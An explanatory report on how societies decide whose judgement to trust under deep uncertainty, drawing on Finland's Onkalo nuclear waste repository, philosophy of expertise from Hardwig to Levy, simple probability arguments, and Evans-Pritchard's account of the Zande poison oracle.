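# How societies choose whose judgement to rely on under deep uncertainty

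## Why societies rely on others' judgement, and what deep uncertainty changes

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or the economy comes from somebody else. This report calls any such source an "adviser", whether it is a doctor, a court, a church, a ritual or, lately, a machine. A person defers to an adviser when they adopt its judgement because it is the adviser's, without having followed the reasons behind it. Philosophers have long argued over when deference is reasonable, while sociologists and anthropologists have asked how particular authorities win and keep a following. Both questions get harder when nobody can check the answer and nobody knows the odds. Policy analysts call this condition deep uncertainty, and governments often have to act under it.

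In October 2026, Finland's government licensed Onkalo, the world's first permanent underground store for spent nuclear fuel. The store is more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock of western Finland and has room for about 6,500 tonnes. Its operator, Posiva, belongs to the two power companies whose reactors produce the waste. Posiva claims that the sealed canisters and a few metres of rock will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years, according to *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

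Nobody now alive will learn whether that is true. Posiva must submit a safety review every ten years, and by the 2120s the tunnels will be full, sealed and handed over to the state, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*. A century of observation covers a thousandth of the period in the claim. Waiting for better evidence would also have been a choice, since most of the world's nuclear waste is in temporary storage, according to the news site TerraDaily. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told News Arena India that deep burial is the "least bad option". He said the copper canisters could eventually corrode, and that how fast remains uncertain.

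### Why nobody can settle it alone

The ministers who granted the licence relied on others to work out the corrosion rate of copper. Under Finnish law they could grant it only if the nuclear regulator, STUK, was in favour, and STUK worked from analyses that Posiva supplied. In late 2025 STUK still had open questions. Posiva had changed the type of clay it planned to use to slow the spread of radioactive material, and STUK's press release *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* listed the effect on long-term safety as something still to assess. In August 2026 STUK concluded that the design met the requirements. So a Finnish voter who thinks the site is safe relies on ministers, who rely on a regulator, whose staff rely in part on the company.

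Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described chains of this kind. He began with things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He proposed that a layperson B can have good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons for a claim, even though B has none of A's evidence. B may not have done the research, may lack the talent to do it, and may be unable to judge or even understand the evidence if A lays it out. Hardwig offered his own "desperate and losing struggle" with first-year calculus as a sign that he might never be able to check relativity theory.

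Asking other people does not solve this problem for B. A patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is good, but that only lengthens the chain by adding another expert to vouch for the first.

Specialists also rely on others within their own field. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced a certain short-lived particle. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. The teams looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One participant told Hardwig that no single university could have run the experiment, and many of the article's authors would not know how a given number in it was reached.

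Hardwig argues that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who holds the evidence. He also ties expertise to sustained inquiry, which makes an expert's view less likely to be wrong only where inquiry is "efficacious", meaning that it brings people closer to the answer. In Onkalo's case, forty years of work on copper, clay and rock has surely done that for many parts of the problem. It is much harder to tell whether it has done so for the behaviour of the whole system over 100,000 years.

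### What deep uncertainty takes away

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. Knight argued that anyone can compute the chances in a game of dice, because the faces are equal. An insurer cannot compute the chance that a house will burn, but can count how many similar houses burned before. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is too unusual for there to be a group of similar cases to count. Knight added that the difference is one of degree, since no situation is completely unlike all others.

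In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) distinguished roulette, life expectancy and the "only moderately uncertain" weather from the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth in 1970. Of the second group he wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, and Keynes thought they behaved as if they had made a proper calculation. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, take current prices to sum up future prospects correctly, and copy the majority because they know their own judgement is worth little here.

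The definition now in use among policy analysts comes from RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of these:

- which model describes how the main forces affect one another
- what probabilities to give the important unknowns
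- how to value the possible outcomes

This is broader than Knight's uncertainty because it includes disagreement and values as well as ignorance. Onkalo fits it only in part. The fuel's radioactivity falls predictably, to about the level of natural uranium ore after 100,000 years. The corrosion of the canisters is less predictable, and presumably so is what people will be doing in western Finland by then. A geologist cannot tell us how much weight a harm to those people should have today.

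Deep uncertainty first removes the repeated cases against which a judgement could be checked. If a weather forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain a hundred times, anyone can count the wet days and expect about seventy. Finland will fill only one Onkalo, its repository for spent nuclear fuel, so nobody can check a forecast about it that way. Knight noticed that when similar cases are lacking, people can classify the decision-maker instead of the decision, by asking how often he has been right in roughly similar matters. He thought that "an astounding number of decisions" rested on such a judgement. But the method needs past answers that somebody could check and that concerned something similar enough to the question at hand.

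Societies also lose feedback on whether the advice was correct, and they may learn little from any that does arrive. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a leak in the first century at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. If the century passes without a leak, the evidence favours the first expert by about five to four, because the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.80. By then both experts are dead, and the evidence is far too weak to show which of them understood the rock better.

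The lack of an agreed model also makes it harder for outsiders to judge experts. When experts share a model, an outsider can ask whether they applied it properly, and other experts can answer. Without one, experts may disagree about which observations count, so the outsider has to pick a side before learning anything from the dispute. In a profile by the science magazine Scientia (2018), Lempert raises a different, political concern, that under deep uncertainty people embrace whichever predictions best justify the solutions they already prefer.

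One response to deep uncertainty is to rely less on prediction. Lempert and colleagues argue that a policy tuned to a single best guess may fail if the future turns out differently. They recommend using computers to test policies against hundreds to millions of imagined futures, then choosing one that does tolerably well in most of them. Onkalo's design is similar in part. In Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026), STUK official Jaakko Leino stressed that safety does not depend on any one structure or material, since the canister, clay and bedrock work together. Being wrong about the clay would therefore do less harm. Somebody still has to decide which futures to imagine and how well the barriers back each other up, and the public has to rely on that judgement too.

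### Trust, reliance and the power to command

People can rely on an organisation without trusting it, because reliance is something they do and trust is an attitude they hold. A resident of Eurajoki, the municipality where the repository is, relies on Posiva's canisters even if she thinks the company is dishonest. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes the two by whether a failure betrays people or only disappoints them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they had only relied on him. The distinction matters for evidence because trust and reliance can diverge. A survey that asks people whether they trust scientists measures the attitude, while vaccination figures come closer to measuring reliance.

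The power to command also differs from authority over belief. A government can license, forbid and fine, which gives its citizens a reason to comply but no reason to think that copper resists corrosion. For that they need an epistemic authority, an adviser who is better placed than they are to get the truth on a subject and whom they recognise as such. STUK has some of both kinds of authority. Its refusal would have blocked the licence by law, but its favourable opinion persuades outsiders only to the extent that they think its staff know about clay.

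The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known classification of authority in *Economy and Society* (1922), where he was concerned with the authority to command. People accept traditional authority because they hold long custom sacred, charismatic authority because they are devoted to an exceptional person, and legal-rational authority because rules entitle the holder of an office to give orders. Real advisers seldom fit just one type. An oracle that a Central African people has consulted for generations has traditional authority, but its users also believe that it detects the truth. The Catholic Church combines custom with a legal order of offices and with what Weber called the charisma of office, which belongs to the priesthood whatever the individual priest is like. A state commission on earthquakes gets its authority from legal rules. Scientists fit the scheme worst. They have degrees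 and appointments like those of Weber's officials, but they ask the public for belief more than obedience, based on what they have found out.

### How people pick whom to copy

People who cannot judge an argument still have to judge the person making it. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White gave an influential account of how they do this in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). In their account, learners seek the company of visibly successful people in order to copy their skills, and in return they give them attention, favours and respect. Because others can see that respect, a newcomer who has never watched anyone hunt can start by learning from whoever the others listen to. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely given standing prestige, and distinguish it from dominance, which a person gets by force or threat.

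The behaviour is easier to test than its evolutionary history. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders had watched one for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that a child would copy the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. Charlotte Brand and colleagues (2020) let adults copy one another's answers in an online quiz. Participants relied on prestige, measured by how often others had copied a player, mainly when they could not see the players' scores.

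That result suggests when prestige is a poor guide. People use it as a stand-in for success, which works only if somebody has at some point seen the success. If the whole group lacks feedback, each newcomer copies the respect of earlier newcomers, and an adviser's standing can grow without anyone checking the advice against the facts. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip similarly argues that people want reliable experts but find reliability very hard to see, whereas public status is easy to see but compatible with being badly misinformed. Prestige earned in one field can also get someone a hearing in another. An epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads may be heard on how to weigh infections against a child's lost schooling, despite having no special knowledge of that question.

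Success is a better cue, though it can also come from luck. If a thousand forecasters predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and that forecaster will get the press coverage. A long record makes luck a less likely explanation, but one-off decisions don't provide one.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Worsnip also discusses, gives some support for following the majority. It shows that a majority is more likely to be right as a group gets larger, provided that each member does better than chance and that they judge independently enough. If 101 independent people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a hundred of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. If all 101 judge independently but are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority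 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows which of these groups they are looking at. Keynes also warned that a consensus formed by copying, on so "flimsy a foundation", can break up suddenly without anyone having learned much.

People also favour advisers who resemble them. In a study by Katherine Kinzler, Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris (2011), preschool children heard two adults speak, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. Each adult then silently showed a different use for an unfamiliar object. The children preferred the use shown by the native speaker, even when both adults had spoken only nonsense, though accent has no bearing on what an object is for. Similarity is a more reasonable cue when the dispute is about values, because an adviser who shares one's priorities may weigh the outcomes as one would oneself. But that adviser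 will often also be the one whose predictions people most want to hear.

People developed these habits for judging other people, and since the early 2020s they have also put their questions to language models. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it replies to questions instead of merely continuing a text. Many recent models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, a step-by-step text that users can sometimes read, in full or in summary. The model generates the trace in the same way as the answer, so the trace may not accurately describe how the answer came about, even when it reads as if it does.

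## The grounds for deferring to someone who knows more

A patient whose two cardiologists disagree about an operation cannot believe both, and she lacks the training to work out which one is right. She faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem of how someone without expertise can tell which claimed expert to believe. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set the terms of the modern debate by listing five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use.

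Goldman wanted to answer Hardwig, who had come to describe lay trust in experts as "blind". Goldman thought a patient could have good reasons for trusting one cardiologist over another. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether laypeople have a comparable way to check people whose expertise is intellectual. He defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, whatever that person's reputation.

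### Listening to the arguments

A layperson could start with the experts' arguments. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only people in the field can assess, from "exoteric" ones, which anyone can check. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the layperson also struggles to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, but she can still follow the debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and never gets a rebuttal in return, Goldman thinks she may infer that this expert knows more.

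To judge experts by how they debate, a novice has to follow the debate from start to finish and tell a real answer from one that is merely fluent. Goldman admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further. In disputes like the one over climate change, he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

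### Counting the experts

She might instead ask how many other experts take each side. She then has to know who counts as an expert and how each of them reached their opinion. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand disciples agreeing with him would add no evidence, though each is as reliable as he is. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but gets every answer from his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Max is almost always right, but there is no point in asking him once you have asked Andrew.

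Goldman proves the point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Call the disputed claim H and the two experts X and Y. Learning that X believes H multiplies the odds on H by this ratio, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

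If Y copies X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. That could be because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasons for mistakes.

Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds and ten experts, each right 70 per cent of the time, all endorse it. If the truth is the only thing linking their opinions, which philosophers call conditional independence, the odds on the hypothesis rise to about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that each of the nine, deciding separately, would accept the tenth expert's opinion 95 per cent of the time if it was right and 85 per cent if it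 was wrong. All nine together then multiply the odds by about 2.7, compared with 2.3 for a single independent expert.

Worsnip reports a reply from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who says that experts are rarely as dependent as the guru's disciples. They do some checking of one another's work before passing it on, so their agreement carries some extra weight. She is right, but the example shows that light checking adds little.

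Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. Some everyday cases support this. A parent who learns that three doctors take their own children to the same paediatrician has learned something about that paediatrician, even if all three simply do as she tells them, because the doctors were better placed than the parent to choose whom to follow. Goldman could fit this into his formula, since doctors are less likely to follow a colleague who is often wrong, but he would then have to accept that even an obedient follower's opinion can be evidence.

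Some reliance on colleagues is a normal part of science, as it was for Hardwig's physicists. Levy's example is a biologist who accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and dismisses whole lines of research because others in her field have abandoned them. An outsider would need to know the field well to tell this reliance from herding. Climate contrarians who accuse climate scientists of groupthink are asking the public to make that judgement.

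### Credentials, interests and past results

A layperson who cannot judge an expert can look to people who already have, such as the university that awarded the expert's degree. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and claims that the examiners themselves accept. The layperson therefore has to know which examiners deserve her confidence, which is the same kind of problem she started with. A field can also certify people in something that nobody can do. Its members could set one another exams, as phrenologists could have, but Grundmann denies that the phrenologist Franz Gall was ever an expert, since nobody can competently read a personality from the shape of a skull.

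In long-running disputes, both sides usually have good credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the campaigners casting doubt on mainstream science.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a layperson with no other information would be right to trust the company studies less.

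Knowing that an expert has an interest in the answer doesn't tell a layperson how much less to trust them. Anyone in Finland can find out that Posiva's owners produce the nuclear waste it buries, but not how far to adjust its corrosion figures as a result. Comparing experts' interests also fails when a whole field shares the same one. Goldman worries about fields whose members exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, which outsiders can hardly detect when every expert they might ask belongs to the field. Levy adds that the corrupting influence of money is not always obvious. Tobacco companies paid for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and those causes were real, though very rare.

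Goldman thinks that an expert's past results may be the best evidence of whom to trust. He argues that laypeople can judge some of these results because some answers become checkable with time, so being able to check an answer doesn't mean they never needed the expert. Today it takes an astronomer to work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on the day people there will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, a driver who has no idea why her car won't start can see that it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. There are countless wrong ways to repair an engine or land a spacecraft on the moon, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Laypeople can then also trust people whom proven experts have trained or recommend.

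Even a mechanic's record is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems. Levy points out that new brake pads that work are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In public disputes, experts often disagree about the results themselves. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, yet other evidence suggests that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, a layperson can hardly use the health effects of recessions to grade the economists who warned in 2020 that lockdowns would damage public health.

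### Can citizens apply such tests?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can make reliable judgements about which scientists to believe. Her checklist covers four things:

- Expertise. Anderson ranks people from laypeople at the bottom, through science graduates and scientists from other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders.
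- Honesty. Conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a person.
- Responsibility. Trustworthy scientists submit their work to peer review, answer criticism and keep away from well-known cranks.
- Consensus. Citizens can look for surveys of the research literature, surveys of the experts and reports by bodies such as national academies.

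Anderson illustrates the point about criticism with an argument over evolution. A denier claims that there are no fossils linking species. A palaeontologist describes a series that leads from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. Even someone who knows no anatomy can see that he hasn't answered. But as Anderson concedes, he could have replied that two of the animals were reptiles, and that would at least have had the form of an answer. Someone applying her test would therefore miss people who make up a reply.

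Anderson tried out the checklist by typing "global warming" into Google. The first lasting result was a Wikipedia article, which led to a 2004 survey of peer-reviewed papers on climate science. Three quarters of the papers endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans had still not drawn the obvious conclusion, which she blamed on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party and people's distrust of experts whose findings clash with their values, rather than on a lack of ability.

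Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria mostly measure status, which will not persuade someone who thinks the institutions that confer it are biased. Under deep uncertainty, the experts may also have no consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is one. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Worsnip discusses, agrees, arguing that an outsider is unlikely to settle a question that experts could not. This seems right as advice about what to believe, but a government may have to act before the experts agree.

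In some fields, only an expert can recognise another expert. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands in *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020). A field is an island when laypeople have no test of their own for expertise in it and it has no link to another field where they have one. Morality and art are probably islands, but orbital mechanics is not, because people who can't follow the equations can see whether the rocket arrives.

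Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field where outsiders have no independent way to test the experts. He does not think laypeople are helpless there, but he describes a "runaway echo chamber", in which someone with poor judgement picks a bad teacher, learns worse standards from that teacher and then uses them to choose the next one. Deep uncertainty can also turn part of a natural science into a cognitive island by removing the feedback that would have tested its experts.

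Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. Other philosophers had already argued that experts are unreliable when they pass judgement on a field outside their own, which they called "epistemic trespassing". Levy argues that a layperson who picks a side in a lasting dispute between experts does much the same thing with less training. To apply Goldman's tests deeply enough to answer a sceptic, she would have to judge whether the experts' agreement was suitably independent or whether funding had distorted their work, and only people who know the field can do that.

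In Levy's view, people use these tests only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust their professors, but a person who starts with unreliable sources can apply the same tests just as carefully and end up trusting unreliable experts. He would therefore focus on improving people's surroundings rather than their technique for judging experts. When people began trading with strangers, governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for the quality of goods and the credit of buyers, and he thinks expertise now needs something similar.

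Levy's case is strongest where somebody is trying to deceive the public, because a sign of expertise loses its value once impostors learn to imitate it. Elsewhere he demands more than Goldman, who asked only whether a layperson could reasonably give one expert more credence than another. A fallible clue is enough for that if it picks out the better expert more often than not. But Levy is right that a layperson can't show that a clue is this reliable without first trusting somebody else.

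### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Once the layperson has found an authority who knows more than she does, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of pre-emption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than adding to them. She compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law still knows that she is in a hurry and what a ticket would cost, but neither affects whether she stops.

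Raz defended pre-emption by comparing two policies, in a passage quoted at length in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). Someone who always adopts the authority's judgement makes mistakes at the authority's rate. Someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight will still sometimes overrule it, and when she does, she makes mistakes at her own, higher rate. Zagzebski adds a comparison between rats and people guessing the colour of a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time, while people tend to choose green about 75 per cent of the time and so are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

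Lackey also gives an example that favours pre-emption. A woman knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and that her colleague is very good at it. If she weighs the colleague's verdict against her own impressions, she is still relying on her own poor judgement.

Lackey nevertheless rejects pre-emption. She and several other critics hold the total evidence view, on which a layperson should treat an expert's word as evidence, perhaps very strong, and weigh it with everything else she knows. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it is rational for her to believe him, despite everything she knows about men and women.

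Defenders of pre-emption answer that people can stop treating someone as an authority. On Zagzebski's view, a patient should do this if her doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills a day. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports Grundmann's suggestion that a layperson can look for disagreement among authorities, mistakes in logic and conflicts with findings in other fields. Jäger replies that a layperson in a thoroughly corrupted society may find none of these. Lackey makes a similar point about people who grow up among white supremacists. They may reflect as conscientiously as they can, but they use standards they learned from the group.

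A layperson may also know something that the authority has overlooked. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned to cruise at 9,500 feet on a long flight. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route and left without explaining. Bocheński eventually obeyed. The story shows how hard it can be for a layperson to find out whether an authority has already considered her reasons, though it doesn't settle whose plan was better.

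Another critic, Katherine Dormandy, argues that an authority's word together with a good independent reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone. Lackey rejects pre-emption entirely, while Jäger and Dormandy accept it in some cases, such as when a layperson has no idea about the question but knows that the authority is highly reliable.

### What weighing both opinions adds

A simple example shows how much depends on this dispute. A layperson and an authority answer the same yes/no questions. The layperson is right 60 per cent of the time and the authority 90 per cent, and they judge independently. Every question then has one of four outcomes:

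| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 54% | 6% |
| Layperson wrong | 36% | 4% |

The layperson and the authority agree on 58 per cent of the questions, and on those they are right on 54 out of every 58, or about 93 per cent. They disagree on the other 42 per cent, where the authority is right on 36 out of every 42, or about 86 per cent. Under pre-emption, the layperson sets her own opinion aside and is 90 per cent confident in the authority's answer to every question. If she weighs both opinions, her confidence in that answer is 93 per cent when they agree and 86 per cent when they don't.

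Whether she pre-empts, replacing her own judgement with the authority's, or weighs both, she ends up with the authority's answer every time and is right on 90 per cent of the questions. Dormandy is correct that the layperson's own judgement contains information, but here it affects only how sure she should be. She would do better under scoring rules, the formulas used to grade forecasts, if she adjusted her confidence accordingly. Her confidence can also affect what she does. Suppose she would accept a risky operation only if she was at least 90 per cent sure that she needed it. If her surgeon recommended it and she disagreed, she would go ahead if she pre-empted and hold off if she weighed both opinions.

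Raz's warning applies to people who misjudge how much weight to give their own opinion. If the layperson sticks to her own answer in a quarter of her disagreements with the expert, chosen at random, her accuracy drops from 90 to 82.5 per cent. To avoid this, she has to know how little weight her opinion deserves, and overconfident people don't know that. Worsnip mentions this as a reason full deference might be the best policy for people as they are, even if an ideal reasoner would do better.

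Whoever is right more often overall must also be right in most of the disagreements, however the two people's errors are related. A layperson therefore needs information that bears on the particular question to justify rejecting an authority's answer. If the authority is right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 60 per cent of the time, the authority's answer counts 9 to 1 in its favour and her contrary judgement counts 3 to 2 against, which leaves 6 to 1 in favour. Further independent evidence would outweigh this if it were stronger than 6 to 1. Six independent laypeople who are each right 60 per cent of the time would outweigh the authority if they all disagreed, since together they count about 11 to 1. The authority's answer may also be wrong because it was very unlikely from the start. A claim that began at 20 to 1 against is still probably false after such an authority has endorsed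 it.

Sometimes a layperson has a better method than the expert for answering a question. Grundmann and Constantin describe an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet. Grundmann and Constantin accept that the layperson should rely on her eyes, but argue that the question is by then outside the astronomer's domain, so the case does not count against pre-emption. Jäger finds this odd, because it implies that the astronomer would also lose her authority over people who did see the comet, as she had predicted.

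### Deference as a formula

Philosophers who describe beliefs as probabilities have a short condition for treating someone as an expert about a claim p:

P(p | the expert's probability for p is x) = x

If I treat someone as an expert and learn only that they give a claim p a probability of x, I give it x as well. When a forecaster I treat as an expert puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, so do I. An adviser's probabilities are called an "expert function" for anyone who treats them this way.

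Someone can accept this condition without accepting pre-emption. The layperson in the example should be 90 per cent confident if all she knows is the authority's answer, and 93 or 86 per cent confident once she has also consulted her own judgement. Pre-emption needs the stronger condition that her confidence stays at 90 per cent whatever else she knows. That is reasonable if the expert has already taken her evidence into account, but usually not otherwise. Jäger, citing unpublished work with Shackel, reports that Bayesian updating generally conflicts with simply adopting an authority's probability. The result of updating depends on how likely the layperson thought the claim was beforehand and how far she trusts the authority.

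The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the expert is well calibrated. To adopt whatever probability the expert announces, a layperson must already expect that things the expert calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The formula expresses that expectation but gives her no reason to hold it. It also provides no guidance when two experts she trusts equally disagree, with one giving a probability of 70 per cent and the other 20 per cent.

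### Why track records run out

The natural source for the figures of 60 and 90 per cent in the example is a record of past answers. Outstanding advisers are easy to spot in such a record. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has about an 81 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of eight yes/no questions right, while someone guessing by coin toss has a chance of less than 4 per cent.

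Advisers on hard questions are seldom that good, and a modest advantage takes far longer to show. Suppose an adviser is right 60 per cent of the time. Statisticians commonly set a test so that a coin would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time and a genuinely better adviser would pass it about 80 per cent of the time. The number of questions needed is then roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

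The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent target. Out of 150 questions, a coin gets about 75 right on average and the adviser about 90, and the pass mark is 86. The formula squares the adviser's advantage over the coin, so halving it makes the test about four times as long. An adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time would need about 600 questions.

All 150 questions in the test must have known answers, and those answers must not depend on one another. Fifty forecasts that all depend on the same election provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones. If an adviser's questions resolve at a rate of one a year, the test would take 150 years. Asking about next month instead of the next century would produce answers sooner, but the test would then measure how well the adviser predicts events a month away.

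## How the Zande poison oracle kept its authority

In the 1920s, a Zande man in Central Africa might ask his poison oracle eight questions in one morning, a rate that would give him 150 answers in nineteen mornings. He could hardly have checked whether the answers were right, because for most of his questions he knew of no better way to learn the truth than the oracle.

The Azande farmed and hunted around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo, in kingdoms that Britain, Belgium and France had divided among their colonies. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived with those in the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan in the late 1920s and published his study of them in 1937. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Brazilian edition of an abridgement, describes a people who treated every death as murder by a witch and blamed witchcraft for most lesser misfortunes.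 Evans-Pritchard compared a Zande blaming witchcraft for ruined groundnuts to an English farmer blaming blight for a failed crop. People therefore needed to know who was bewitching them, and they asked the oracle.

### Asking the poison

The poison, *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. Chemists in England later found that a sample acted much like strychnine. A few men met at the edge of the fields at eight or nine in the morning, away from women and, they hoped, from witches. One of them, the operator, mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid through a leaf filter into the beak of a young fowl. Another, the questioner, then addressed the poison inside the bird, sometimes for five or ten minutes, setting out the facts as carefully as he would before a prince. In an adultery case, he repeatedly told the poison to kill the fowl if the accused man was guilty and to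 spare it if he was not. Most birds got one or two doses, and a few got up to four. The operator shook the bird and put it on the ground, where it either died in convulsions or walked away.

The questioner then repeated the first verdict to the poison and asked it to confirm this by sparing a second fowl if the first had died, or killing it if the first had lived. If both fowls died or both lived, the verdict was void and the men had to ask again another day. They often used only one fowl for small matters, partly to save poison, but a legal case required two.

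The Azande also had cheaper oracles, such as a rubbing board that older men carried and one that used termites. The poison oracle outranked these. In one session, the men asked it whether a man named Sueyo had caused someone's illness, as the rubbing board had indicated. The fowl survived, which cleared him. A prince's poison oracle outranked a householder's, and the king's outranked everyone's. Until British forces killed him in 1905, King Gbudwe could use his oracle to overturn the verdict of a provincial governor's oracle.

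The king's oracle was "no different in kind or technique from the others", as the anthropologist David Zeitlyn notes in *Spiders In and Out of Court*, though princes did guard their poison more closely. People considered some princes' poison more reliable than others', partly because of how events turned out and partly because of whether the king's oracle agreed. If two oracles answer at random, the higher one will contradict the lower about half the time. Each contradiction counted against the lower oracle, and no higher oracle could contradict the king's.

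The people who controlled the oracle were relatively safe from it. Poison and fowls were expensive, so young men depended on their elders to consult it for them. Custom barred nearly all women from consulting it. According to *Witchcraft*, a journal article from the colonial period, nobody accused the nobility, and rich commoners were safer than poor ones.

### What the second fowl adds

Suppose that each fowl dies with probability q, whatever the truth of the matter, and that one bird's fate doesn't affect the other's. The two tests then have these possible results:

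| First fowl | Second fowl | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty | q(1 − q) |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent | (1 − q)q |
| Dies | Dies | Void | q² |
| Lives | Lives | Void | (1 − q)² |

A double test gives a verdict only if one fowl dies and the other survives. If each fowl independently has a probability q of dying, this happens 2q(1 − q) of the time, which is at most half, when q is 0.5. In one session that Evans-Pritchard recorded, five of the eight fowls died. At that rate, about 47 per cent of double tests would give a verdict.

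The verdict carries no information, because a guilty man and an innocent man have the same chance, q(1 − q), of being found guilty. The ratio in Goldman's formula is therefore 1, so the odds of guilt do not change. Someone who thought the accused was 30 per cent likely to be guilty should still think so after the oracle finds him guilty.

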